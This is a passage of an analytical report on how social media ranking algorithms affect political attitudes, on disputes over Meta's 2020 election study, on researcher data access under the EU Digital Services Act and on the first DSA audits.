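An extension can also change the feed. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to reorder the X feeds of American partisans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it expressed at least four. In one experiment the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, and in the other it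 inserted extra ones. Control groups kept their normal feeds, and 1,256 people completed the study.

After a week, people who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the US. The 95% interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The study didn't test whether the changes last.

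Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, welcome the method because experiments on real feeds usually need the platform's collaboration, which platforms rarely give. However, the experiment tests the researchers' ranking rather than X's. It shows that people become more hostile if a feed shows them more polarising posts, but not that X's feed does so. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking did raise the amount of hostile content in 2023. Together with the experiment, their finding makes a reasonable case that the ranking worsens partisan feeling, although the two studies measured hostility differently and the platform had changed in between.

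### Paying people to switch feeds

X lets users choose between its ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers can experiment on X's own ranking by paying people to use a particular setting. Gauthier and colleagues did this with 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Roughly a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so they could test both the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off.

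Switching on the ranked feed moved political opinions to the right. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25% of those assigned to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those assigned to the ranked feed also became less favourable to Ukraine's president and gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. On an index of all such questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small for one person but could matter across an electorate. The switch did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

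Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because of whom people follow. Users newly exposed to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users later switched the algorithm off. Long-time users of the ranked feed have already made such choices, and removing the algorithm doesn't undo them.

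The researchers also asked some participants to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting. Posts with a conservative slant were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts were 3% more likely, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. These figures measure amplification against a chronological baseline, but the same study shows that this baseline is flawed.

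People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study might be unusually easy to influence, or differ in some other way the researchers couldn't measure. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference between switching on and switching off, but it can't rule out differences in personality. The researchers also relied mostly on participants' own reports, in which about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed, though X could have checked this for everyone.

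### Experiments inside the company

Twitter had better data and a much larger experiment. When it introduced the ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed. By 2020 this group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked for Twitter, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted a post as seen only if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second, which no outsider could observe.

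"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" covered posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about ranked feeds.

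When Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, however, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because reach counts a person once, however many of a party's politicians that person sees. Take two parties with two politicians each, again with invented numbers:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of each politician, chronological → ranked | 10 → 20 people | 10 → 20 people |
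| Amplification of each politician | 100% | 100% |
| Overlap between the two audiences, chronological | Complete | Complete |
| Overlap between the two audiences, ranked | Complete | None |
| Reach of the party, chronological → ranked | 10 → 20 people | 10 → 40 people |
| Amplification of the party | 100% | 300% |

If a regulator asked whether the feed favours party B, the answer would depend on whether it meant the party or its politicians. The study's results for American news similarly depended on whose ratings of media bias it used. Under one organisation's ratings, the ranking amplified partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones, and those on the right marginally more than those on the left. Under another's, it amplified strongly partisan left-wing outlets notably little, and most of the other differences were minor.

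Even Twitter couldn't run a clean experiment on its own feed. As in other A/B tests of feeds, people in the chronological group still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had found and shared, which probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. Twitter had also been using the comparison to improve its ranking, so the ranking kept changing during the experiment.

### Facebook's emergency changes

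*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. For three months around the 2020 US election, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

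The paper was one of six from the project that Tech Policy Press lists in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Meta, which owns both platforms, promoted the studies in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), saying that no technology company had entered such a partnership before, that the outside researchers had full independence, and that it did not pay them. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to University College Dublin, but had no right to approve the paper before publication.

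In September 2024 *Science*, which had published the study, printed a challenge to it. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment. Meta designed these "break-glass" measures, as it called them, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The control group kept the ranked feed, so the baseline changed partway through. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported this. Bagchi and colleagues took their account of the changes from press coverage and the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

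They then estimated the size of the problem from another set of Facebook data. After the election, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency changes, the ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported. Assume the changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% from election day until the experiment ended, which was 51 of its 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. The normal ranked feed would then have had about 68 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the chronological feed, or 32% fewer, compared with the reported 41%. If the cut had applied to the whole experiment, the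 difference would shrink to about 22%. These figures are only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge in election falsehoods may have distorted the 24%.

Courthouse News reports that the original authors replied in a letter that appeared alongside the challenge. They could also point to their paper's caution that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not have learned from it that the actual system had changed during the study. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a later exchange with two of the authors, adds that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It also objects that academics who use a platform's own categories and classifiers produce findings that others can't replicate.

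The journal's editors discussed the criticism in an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, they wanted to qualify the paper's conclusions more prominently than a letter would.

The finding about attitudes is harder to assess. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of Facebook, and finding no difference is little evidence about the normal version. The experiment also tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed. On X, leaving the ranked feed had no effect on opinions either, even though joining it did. These points don't prove that Facebook's ranking polarised anyone, but they do make the experiment weak evidence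 that it didn't.

By then the Facebook study's result had already influenced how others saw the subject. In a 2024 *Nature* review of misinformation research, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues called it a common misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. Bagchi and colleagues cite the review as an example of how readers had interpreted the Facebook study. But the review also had other support, including evidence that such exposure is low on average and heaviest among a small fringe who seek it out.

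Meta didn't pay the outside researchers and couldn't veto the paper, and the researchers had declared their design in advance. These arrangements dealt with the obvious risks, but they didn't oblige Meta to keep its ranking constant or publish a record of what it changed. The public still doesn't know the timing and exact effects of most of the 63 measures. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could alter its feed to improve its image. They don't accuse Meta of this, and the election was reason enough for the changes.

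Independent studies have the same weakness. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its ranking during their experiment without their knowing. The critics had this problem too, because they relied on a dataset that Meta had not updated since 2022. A dated log of significant ranking changes would help all of these researchers, and would be much less of a burden for a company than opening its systems.

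If Bagchi and colleagues are right, the original experiment missed that Meta had substantially cut the share of untrustworthy news on Facebook by changing the ranking. Meta later withdrew the measures, and some employees have said it did so for the sake of growth.

### From an effect to its cause

An audit can show that a feed leans one way without showing why. The researchers who audited TikTok say they cannot tell whether the Republican skew came from deliberate design, from the system's response to what people post and watch, or from both. A regulator's options depend on the cause. If staff wrote a rule that favoured one party, the regulator could order them to remove it. If the model learned that attacks on Democrats hold people's attention, there is no such rule, and the company would have to change what the ranking rewards. If Republicans simply made more videos that people liked, it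 isn't clear that the company did anything wrong.

Comparing audits can rule out some explanations. Studies of Twitter or X in 2020, 2023 and 2024 used three different methods, and all found some lean to the right. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so his ownership can't be the whole cause, though he may have strengthened the effect. Engagement could also explain the lean. Posts in X's ranked feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and conservative posts may have attracted more of them. Ye and colleagues mention another possibility, that X favours authors who pay for its subscription.

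Access to company data doesn't guarantee an explanation. Huszár and colleagues had Twitter's own records but could only suggest that parties use the platform differently, and they left the cause to later research. Finding it would require changing one part of the ranking at a time, much as Piccardi and colleagues changed the supply of polarising posts. TikTok, for example, could rerun its ranking on the same users and videos with less weight on watch time and see whether the skew shrinks. Outsiders can't run that test, but they have given a regulator a reason to ask for it.

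The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on economic policy, lists the TikTok audit in its monitor of AI incidents under the title *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections* (2026). The entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, and the OECD has no power to make TikTok respond to the audit.

Audits do well on two of the tests of a usable explanation because they concern a particular service and other researchers can check them, especially when the auditors release their data and code, as Milli and colleagues did. Their publication speed varies more. Ye and colleagues posted their results in the month their data collection ended, but the Facebook study appeared two and a half years after the election, and the *Nature* article on X's feed appeared nearly as long after its experiment.

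The fourth test, whether an official could base a decision on the result, is the hardest for an audit to pass. A company accused of amplifying one party by 50% can answer with a different baseline, under which it suppresses that party by 25%. Unless the regulator has specified a baseline beforehand, it will have to argue over which one to use before it can address what the feed does.

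## Researchers' access to platform data

Auditors can record what a feed shows, but the company holds much of the data that would explain it, such as each user's watch time and the results of its own experiments. For years researchers depended on whatever data companies chose to share, and most of those arrangements have ended or shrunk. The DSA now gives researchers a legal right to platform data, but by September 2026 nobody had obtained a company's internal records through it.

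### The end of voluntary access

In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data through Social Science One, a body that two American academics set up to pass company data to independent researchers. The main data set covered web links shared on Facebook and how many users saw and clicked each one. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed posts. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leaning it couldn't estimate. Anyone who had used the data to describe Americans in general had to recheck their work.

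Twitter gave researchers more access. From 2021, its academic programme let them collect 10 million posts a month through an API, an interface for software. According to *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025), Twitter ended free access in February 2023 and closed the academic programme the same year. Its new prices rose to $5,000 a month for a million posts, a rate at which the old academic allowance would cost $50,000 a month. The change stopped many research projects and ended Botometer, a tool that estimated whether an account was automated. Reddit began charging five months later, which ended outside access to Pushshift, an archive of its posts.

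Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to see in near real time which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, is free but open only to people who pass an approval process.

Burnat and Davidson found that the companies kept selling data to commercial partners or sharing it with them while restricting researchers' access. They also matched the restrictions at four platforms with AI launches by the same companies, usually less than six months apart. They argue that oversight shrinks as platforms rely more on AI. The timing is weak evidence, because these companies launched AI features so often that almost any restriction would have fallen close to one. But the companies had a plausible motive. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) say in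 *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that platforms have been closing off their data partly to stop rival AI developers from training on it.

### Public data

Article 40 of the DSA offers researchers two routes. Under paragraph 12 they can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, such as posts and like counts. Under paragraph 4 they can apply to a national authority for data that isn't public. (Regulators can also demand data for themselves under the same article.)

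The public route has lighter conditions. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and need it for research on systemic risks in the EU. They can work for a university or a non-profit organisation. The platform must supply the data without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. But the platform also processes the applications, so it makes the first decision on whether its own critics qualify.

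Researchers can use public data to see that a false claim collected two million likes, but not who saw it or whether the ranking put it in front of them. Public data is better suited to tracking what spreads. In October 2025, the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory asked several large platforms for a daily overview of the most viral posts in each EU country, as AlgorithmWatch's *Reality check and a special present* (2025) describes. Such an overview would restore part of what CrowdTangle offered.

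Researchers who are refused data by a platform can complain to the Commission or a national authority, but the Commission doesn't give opinions on single cases and acts if it suspects a systemic breach. The courts may be quicker. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data about the German election later that month, and X challenged the order. Peers notes that the EU's courts haven't yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves, so suing may not remain an option.

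### The case against X

The Commission's most important decision on researcher access was against X. In July 2024, the Commission issued preliminary findings that X was failing to give researchers access to its public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. According to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026), €40 million of that was for failures on researcher access. The rest was for the checkmark and the advertising repository.

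The Commission found that X had interpreted the eligibility rules too strictly, reviewed applications slowly and badly, and tightly limited how much data researchers could collect. X's terms also barred researchers from scraping (using software to copy public posts from its pages). According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, under the decision platforms can't use prices to restrict research, reject applicants because of where they work or live, or ban scraping by contract. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk", which had limited the subjects researchers could study.

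These rules would have prevented some of the 2023 losses, since X's prices were the main obstacle for many projects. They probably help sock-puppet audits less, because a personalised feed is harder to describe as publicly accessible data.

Every very large platform must keep an advertising repository, a searchable public archive of the advertisements it has shown. Researchers use such archives to find scams and covert political campaigns. The Commission found that X's archive was slow enough to be an obstacle and lacked basic information such as an advertisement's content and the legal entity that paid for it.

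X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researcher access (Commission announcement, reprinted by EU Reporter). X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. The Commission accepted the plan on 15 July 2026 (Reuters, *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*). X promised free access to public data through its API, better screening of applicants and much faster decisions (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). For the archive, it promised better search, faster responses and more information about each advertisement (CDE Almería, *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X*).

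The Board for Digital Services, on which the national authorities sit, had judged the plan inadequate overall. The Commission accepted it anyway and said it would monitor X closely, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, until about mid-January 2027. By then, two and a half years will have passed since the preliminary findings, and more than three since the duty took effect in 2023. Researchers who wanted to follow the June 2024 European elections on X can still collect the posts that remain, but not those that users have since deleted.

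Other companies have faced the same complaint. AliExpress settled in June 2025 by making binding commitments, some on researcher access. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also in breach, because their burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

### An application for internal data

Applicants for internal data go through a stricter procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025). These detailed rules, known as the delegated act, have been in force since 29 October 2025. They list examples of what researchers may request, including individual users' viewing histories, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, the results of A/B tests, and changelogs for moderation systems. Viewing histories would show what people saw, and A/B test results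 might supply the baseline that outside audits lack. With access to a changelog, researchers might have learned of Facebook's emergency ranking changes in 2020.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied for data access on the day the application portal opened. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work in practice.

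Applicants must first say which data they need, which is hard when only the company knows what it has. The delegated act therefore requires each platform to publish a catalogue of its data, but the catalogue needn't be complete. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) compares requesting data outside the catalogue to ordering food without knowing what is in the kitchen. The Dutch team asked for public posts that TikTok's own research interface failed to deliver reliably. It also asked for non-public material: reshares outside the app, posts reported by users, and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

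Applicants send the request to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA, either in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The Dutch team applied to the Dutch coordinator, which could give only a non-binding opinion. The decision was up to Coimisiún na Meán, the coordinator in Ireland, where TikTok and most other very large platforms are based. Coimisiún na Meán had to check the applicants' affiliations, independence and funding, whether the research needed the data, how the team would protect the data, and whether the results would be public.

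On 19 February 2026 it refused, finding that the application failed on five of seven points. The team hadn't adequately justified the data and time frames, shown that it could meet the security requirements, or explained what it could publish without exposing personal data. It also hadn't said enough about its independence from commercial interests. The most surprising failure was on affiliation, because the researchers worked full time at their universities but their proof wasn't in an official language of the deciding authority. Coimisiún na Meán now warns applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that it will assess only documents in English or Irish.

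Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the refusal. They had treated the application like a grant application, when it was a legal procedure that someone could later contest in court. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also applied before the authorities had published much of their guidance, so later applicants should be able to avoid some of these mistakes. Their case shows that even experts on the law can fail to prove where they work, but one refusal isn't enough to judge how the system treats good applications.

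If the coordinator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", a formal demand specifying the data and how to provide it. TikTok could then have asked for changes, for example because it didn't have the data or disclosure would endanger the security of its service. Commercial interests can justify a more secure form of access, but they aren't an automatic ground for refusal. If the two sides still disagreed, TikTok could have asked for mediation, which is voluntary and doesn't bind the coordinator.

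| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator in the platform's country | 80 working days, but the coordinator can extend this |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Mediation, if the platform asks for it | Platform, coordinator and mediator | Up to 40 working days |
| Provide the data | Platform | A reasonable period, set in the request |

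Van de Kerkhof calculates that the first four steps can take up to 150 working days, about seven months, before any extension. A researcher on a short contract could run out of funding before the data arrived. The researcher also has no formal role when the coordinator and platform discuss how to provide the data, although a poor choice could make the study impossible. If a platform objects that it doesn't hold the data, the coordinator has few ways to check.

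### The first year of applications

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media platforms, and common subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official acknowledged that no researcher had obtained any data at that time (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Four months later, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that the coordinators had still not approved any applications. Bruns's notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026), summarise her talk.

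The number of applications alone probably doesn't explain this, since 49 in under seven months is about seven a month, but each one takes a lot of work. Weller said the coordinators review applications very closely and go back to researchers several times. Most of this work falls on Ireland. A study comparing several platforms needs a separate application for each, and the catalogues that should help researchers write precise requests were still highly superficial.

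AlgorithmWatch was among the first to apply, with a request about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the links in search results. In September 2025 its staff searched for information about the German government, and several summaries still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, four months after he had left office. AlgorithmWatch also suspects that the summaries keep people from visiting the news sites that supply the information. Outsiders can collect errors like the one about Scholz, but only Google knows how many users read a summary and go no further. The group therefore asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search, as its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains.

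This was the group's second attempt. On 17 February 2024, when the right was supposed to take effect, it had applied for data on chatbot use before that year's European elections. The Commission hadn't finished the detailed rules, so AlgorithmWatch had to wait 20 months for a working procedure, until long after the elections. The coordinators had approved nothing by mid-September 2026, so the group had no data on AI Overviews either. The subject may attract more applicants now that ChatGPT is also a designated service.

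### Privacy, misuse and cost

Platforms have reasons to be careful with users' data. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 revealed that a university researcher had used a quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and had passed it to a political consultancy. When the Commission was drafting the delegated act, platforms argued that researchers would handle sensitive data negligently. Bruns points out in his notes that the same companies regularly sell data. This is a good reply for public posts, but it is weaker for viewing histories, which can reveal a person's health, sexuality or politics.

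For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, often called a secure room. Researchers log in and run their analysis there, and the raw data never leaves. A platform or a third party may run the environment. A third party seems better for contentious studies, because a platform running its own secure room might be able to see what its critics were looking for.

Burnat and Davidson also recommend differential privacy, in which the data holder adds random noise to each published figure so that the results are almost the same whether or not any one person is in the data. Suppose the noise typically shifts a count by about 14. A count of 50,000 viewers would be off by only 0.03%, but a count of 20 viewers in one small town would be useless. The method therefore suits studies of large populations better than studies of small groups, who may be the people most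 at risk. Burnat and Davidson conclude that the remaining barriers are institutional, not technical. That seems right for most questions about what a feed amplifies, since these concern large numbers of people.

Neither design ensures that the data is complete. Facebook added noise to the Social Science One data to protect privacy, and the data also lacked half of the company's American users. The delegated act helps somewhat by requiring platforms to supply codebooks and changelogs and barring them from restricting researchers' analytical tools. Researchers can then compare the company's figures with data from other sources, such as donated viewing histories. Giglietto discovered the missing users through a similar comparison, between two of Facebook's publications.

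Some platforms proposed another arrangement to Pierri and colleagues, in which researchers would state their hypotheses and the company would test them. No personal data would leave the company, but researchers would have to trust its account of the tests. Researchers in the joint study of the 2020 US election had more access than this, and Meta's emergency changes still went unreported. The project's official independent observer concluded that laws enabling independent research were indispensable.

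Governments could also misuse the data. Universities anywhere in the world can apply, and van de Kerkhof worries that a state could pressure a university to hand over Europeans' personal data. The Commission's draft would have required coordinators to consult a data protection authority, but the final version only allows them to. After approval, the Irish coordinator can end a researcher's access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, but that wouldn't retrieve data that had already been copied. Secure rooms make it less likely that a government will obtain the data, or that a rival AI developer will obtain it for training.

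All of these safeguards cost money, and researchers are the least able to pay. Universities also have much smaller legal teams than platforms. Pierri and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding and need funding to get through the application process. They suggest sorting data sets by sensitivity and attaching standard agreements and safeguards to each level. A request for the daily view counts of public posts would then need less scrutiny than one for teenagers' viewing histories. This would also save work for the platforms and the Irish coordinator, which makes it one of the more promising proposals.

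Strict confidentiality can also make a finished study hard to check or publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that contracts may bar researchers from sharing the data with journal reviewers, so nobody outside the team could reproduce the result. Some findings may be too sensitive to publish in the usual way. Because the coordinators must publish an overview of each approved request, a second team could request the same data, but it would have to go through the whole procedure again.

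## Platforms' own risk assessments and the auditors who check them

Outside researchers are still waiting for platforms' internal data, but the auditors that platforms hire already have a right to see it. Among other things, they check a yearly report in which each very large platform assesses the harms its own service may cause. These systemic risk assessments are meant to be the fullest explanations the DSA requires, but the public has learned little from most of them, and auditors have seldom objected. They still matter because a careless assessment breaches the law, and in May 2026 one cost the online marketplace Temu €200 million.

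### The yearly cycle

Article 34 of the DSA requires every very large platform to assess its systemic risks at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and goods, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The company must consider how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation affect each risk, and keep the supporting documents. It must also do an extra assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. TikTok skipped this step for TikTok Lite Rewards, which gave people points for watching videos, and later withdrew it from the EU.

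Under Article 35, the company must then reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*, the first assessments contained little, if anything, that companies hadn't already published in their content policies and terms of service.

Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, including data about its algorithms, and answer the auditor's questions. It also hands over its internal benchmarks, its own definitions of the vague words in the Act. Some of these appear in the published audit reports, which show, for example, that Facebook defines "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) counts such benchmarks among the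 few useful revelations in the reports.

An auditor must reach its opinions with "reasonable assurance", which the audit rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) define as high but not absolute confidence that the audit hasn't missed an omission, a misrepresentation or an error. For each duty, the auditor can give one of three opinions: "positive" if the platform complied, "negative" if it didn't, and "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion. Under the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, any opinion other than "positive" must come with specific recommendations and a timetable.

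The platform has a month to respond with an "audit implementation report", which must either adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing them. Within three months of receiving the audit, it publishes the risk assessment, the audit report and its response, and may black out confidential passages. The cycle is slow. The first audits covered a period that began in August 2023, but the public could not read them until late 2024, up to 15 months after the events they described.

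### What the auditors found

Platforms have published two full rounds of audits, covering 19 services in 2024 and 23 in 2025. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X hired FTI Consulting instead, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI.

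KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 of 23 services with a negative overall opinion in the second round. A service can get a negative overall opinion even if it complies with nearly all of the obligations, which Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts as 178. On individual obligations, 79% of the second-round opinions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. The negative share was 11% a year earlier.

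Part of that improvement may not be real. The three percentages add up to 100, so they must leave out the obligations on which an auditor gave no opinion. If an auditor finds a breach of an obligation one year and gives no opinion on it the next year, the breach drops out of the average and compliance seems to have risen.

The second-round opinions on a few duties show where auditors do find fault:

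| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what became of their reports of illegal content (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the service's design affects those risks (34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents (34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
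| Reduce the risks (35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Describe the recommender system's main parameters (27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling (38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors found most breaches where the law sets concrete requirements. An auditor can check whether a platform answers people who report illegal posts by sampling reports and looking for replies. No comparable test exists for whether a platform has diligently assessed its effect on elections, and auditors almost never concluded that a platform had failed to do so.

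The auditors' opinions on recommender systems were even milder. In the first round, 13% to 25% of opinions on these duties were negative, depending on the provision, and in the second round none were. Yet KPMG also reports that many platforms still give too little detail about how they weight the parameters. Article 27 requires that detail, so auditors seem to have responded to a legal shortfall with comments rather than a negative opinion.

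Auditors can make checks that no outsider can. EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommendation models and concluded that the main parameters matched the ones YouTube had published. Nobody has yet done this for X's live feed. But EY said it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, because algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and argues that the possibility of malfunction is a reason to investigate. The audit rules require tests of algorithms only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance, but he thinks research, press coverage and whistleblowers had given auditors plenty of grounds for doubt.

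KPMG was more candid about TikTok's controls for changing recommendations, saying it could not determine whether they had worked throughout the year because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. Undisclosed changes of this kind also undermined the Facebook election study. *Beyond the Checkbox* found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY passed YouTube on a duty that depends on telling minors from adults, without giving a figure for how accurately YouTube does so. If that pattern holds, a platform is better off with an auditor that doesn't discuss its own uncertainty.

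*Beyond the Checkbox* traces many of these weaknesses to methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These methods suit a ledger, which works the same way until somebody changes it, but not a recommender system, which keeps learning from new data. The study proposes that auditors also use sock-puppet audits.

### Whose definition counts

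Holznagel's most damaging finding is that EY agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. EY's report also makes Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. EY therefore largely checked whether Facebook complied with Meta's reading of the law.

The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For the audit, "reasonable certainty" meant the age the user had stated. Under this definition, Meta could show such advertising to a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 and still comply. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember a user's choice of a feed without profiling. EY hadn't asked what an effective choice would require, and it didn't mention the problem.

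Auditors also interpret the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on their duty to let influencers label paid content. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to have inconsistent views of what the duty was. Zornetta (2026) reviewed the audits of nineteen services in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and likewise found significant problems with how auditors verified companies' transparency practices.

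When auditors reviewed risk assessments, they mostly fell back on checking procedure. Albert read all nineteen first-round reports and found that auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process and whether it had linked each risk to a safeguard. The auditors of at least three services, AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own assessment. They could not say that a particular feature should have had an assessment, because nobody had set a threshold for "critical impact".

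Auditors can fairly reply that the law gave them no benchmarks. KPMG, one of the auditors, attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to broad and subjective interpretation and sees a need for more guidance. Holznagel answers that nobody can assess compliance with a law without interpreting it, and that disagreement among auditors would help regulators and courts work out what the law means. FTI showed that auditors can interpret the law themselves. It used readability tests to decide whether X's terms were in plain language, and named the benchmark it applied.

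Holznagel's answer is convincing for duties like that one, but less so for risks to democracy, where an accounting firm's view of how much risk is acceptable would carry little authority. Some benchmarks are now emerging, such as the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, but Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expect auditors to draw on them in the third round.

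### Declining to judge

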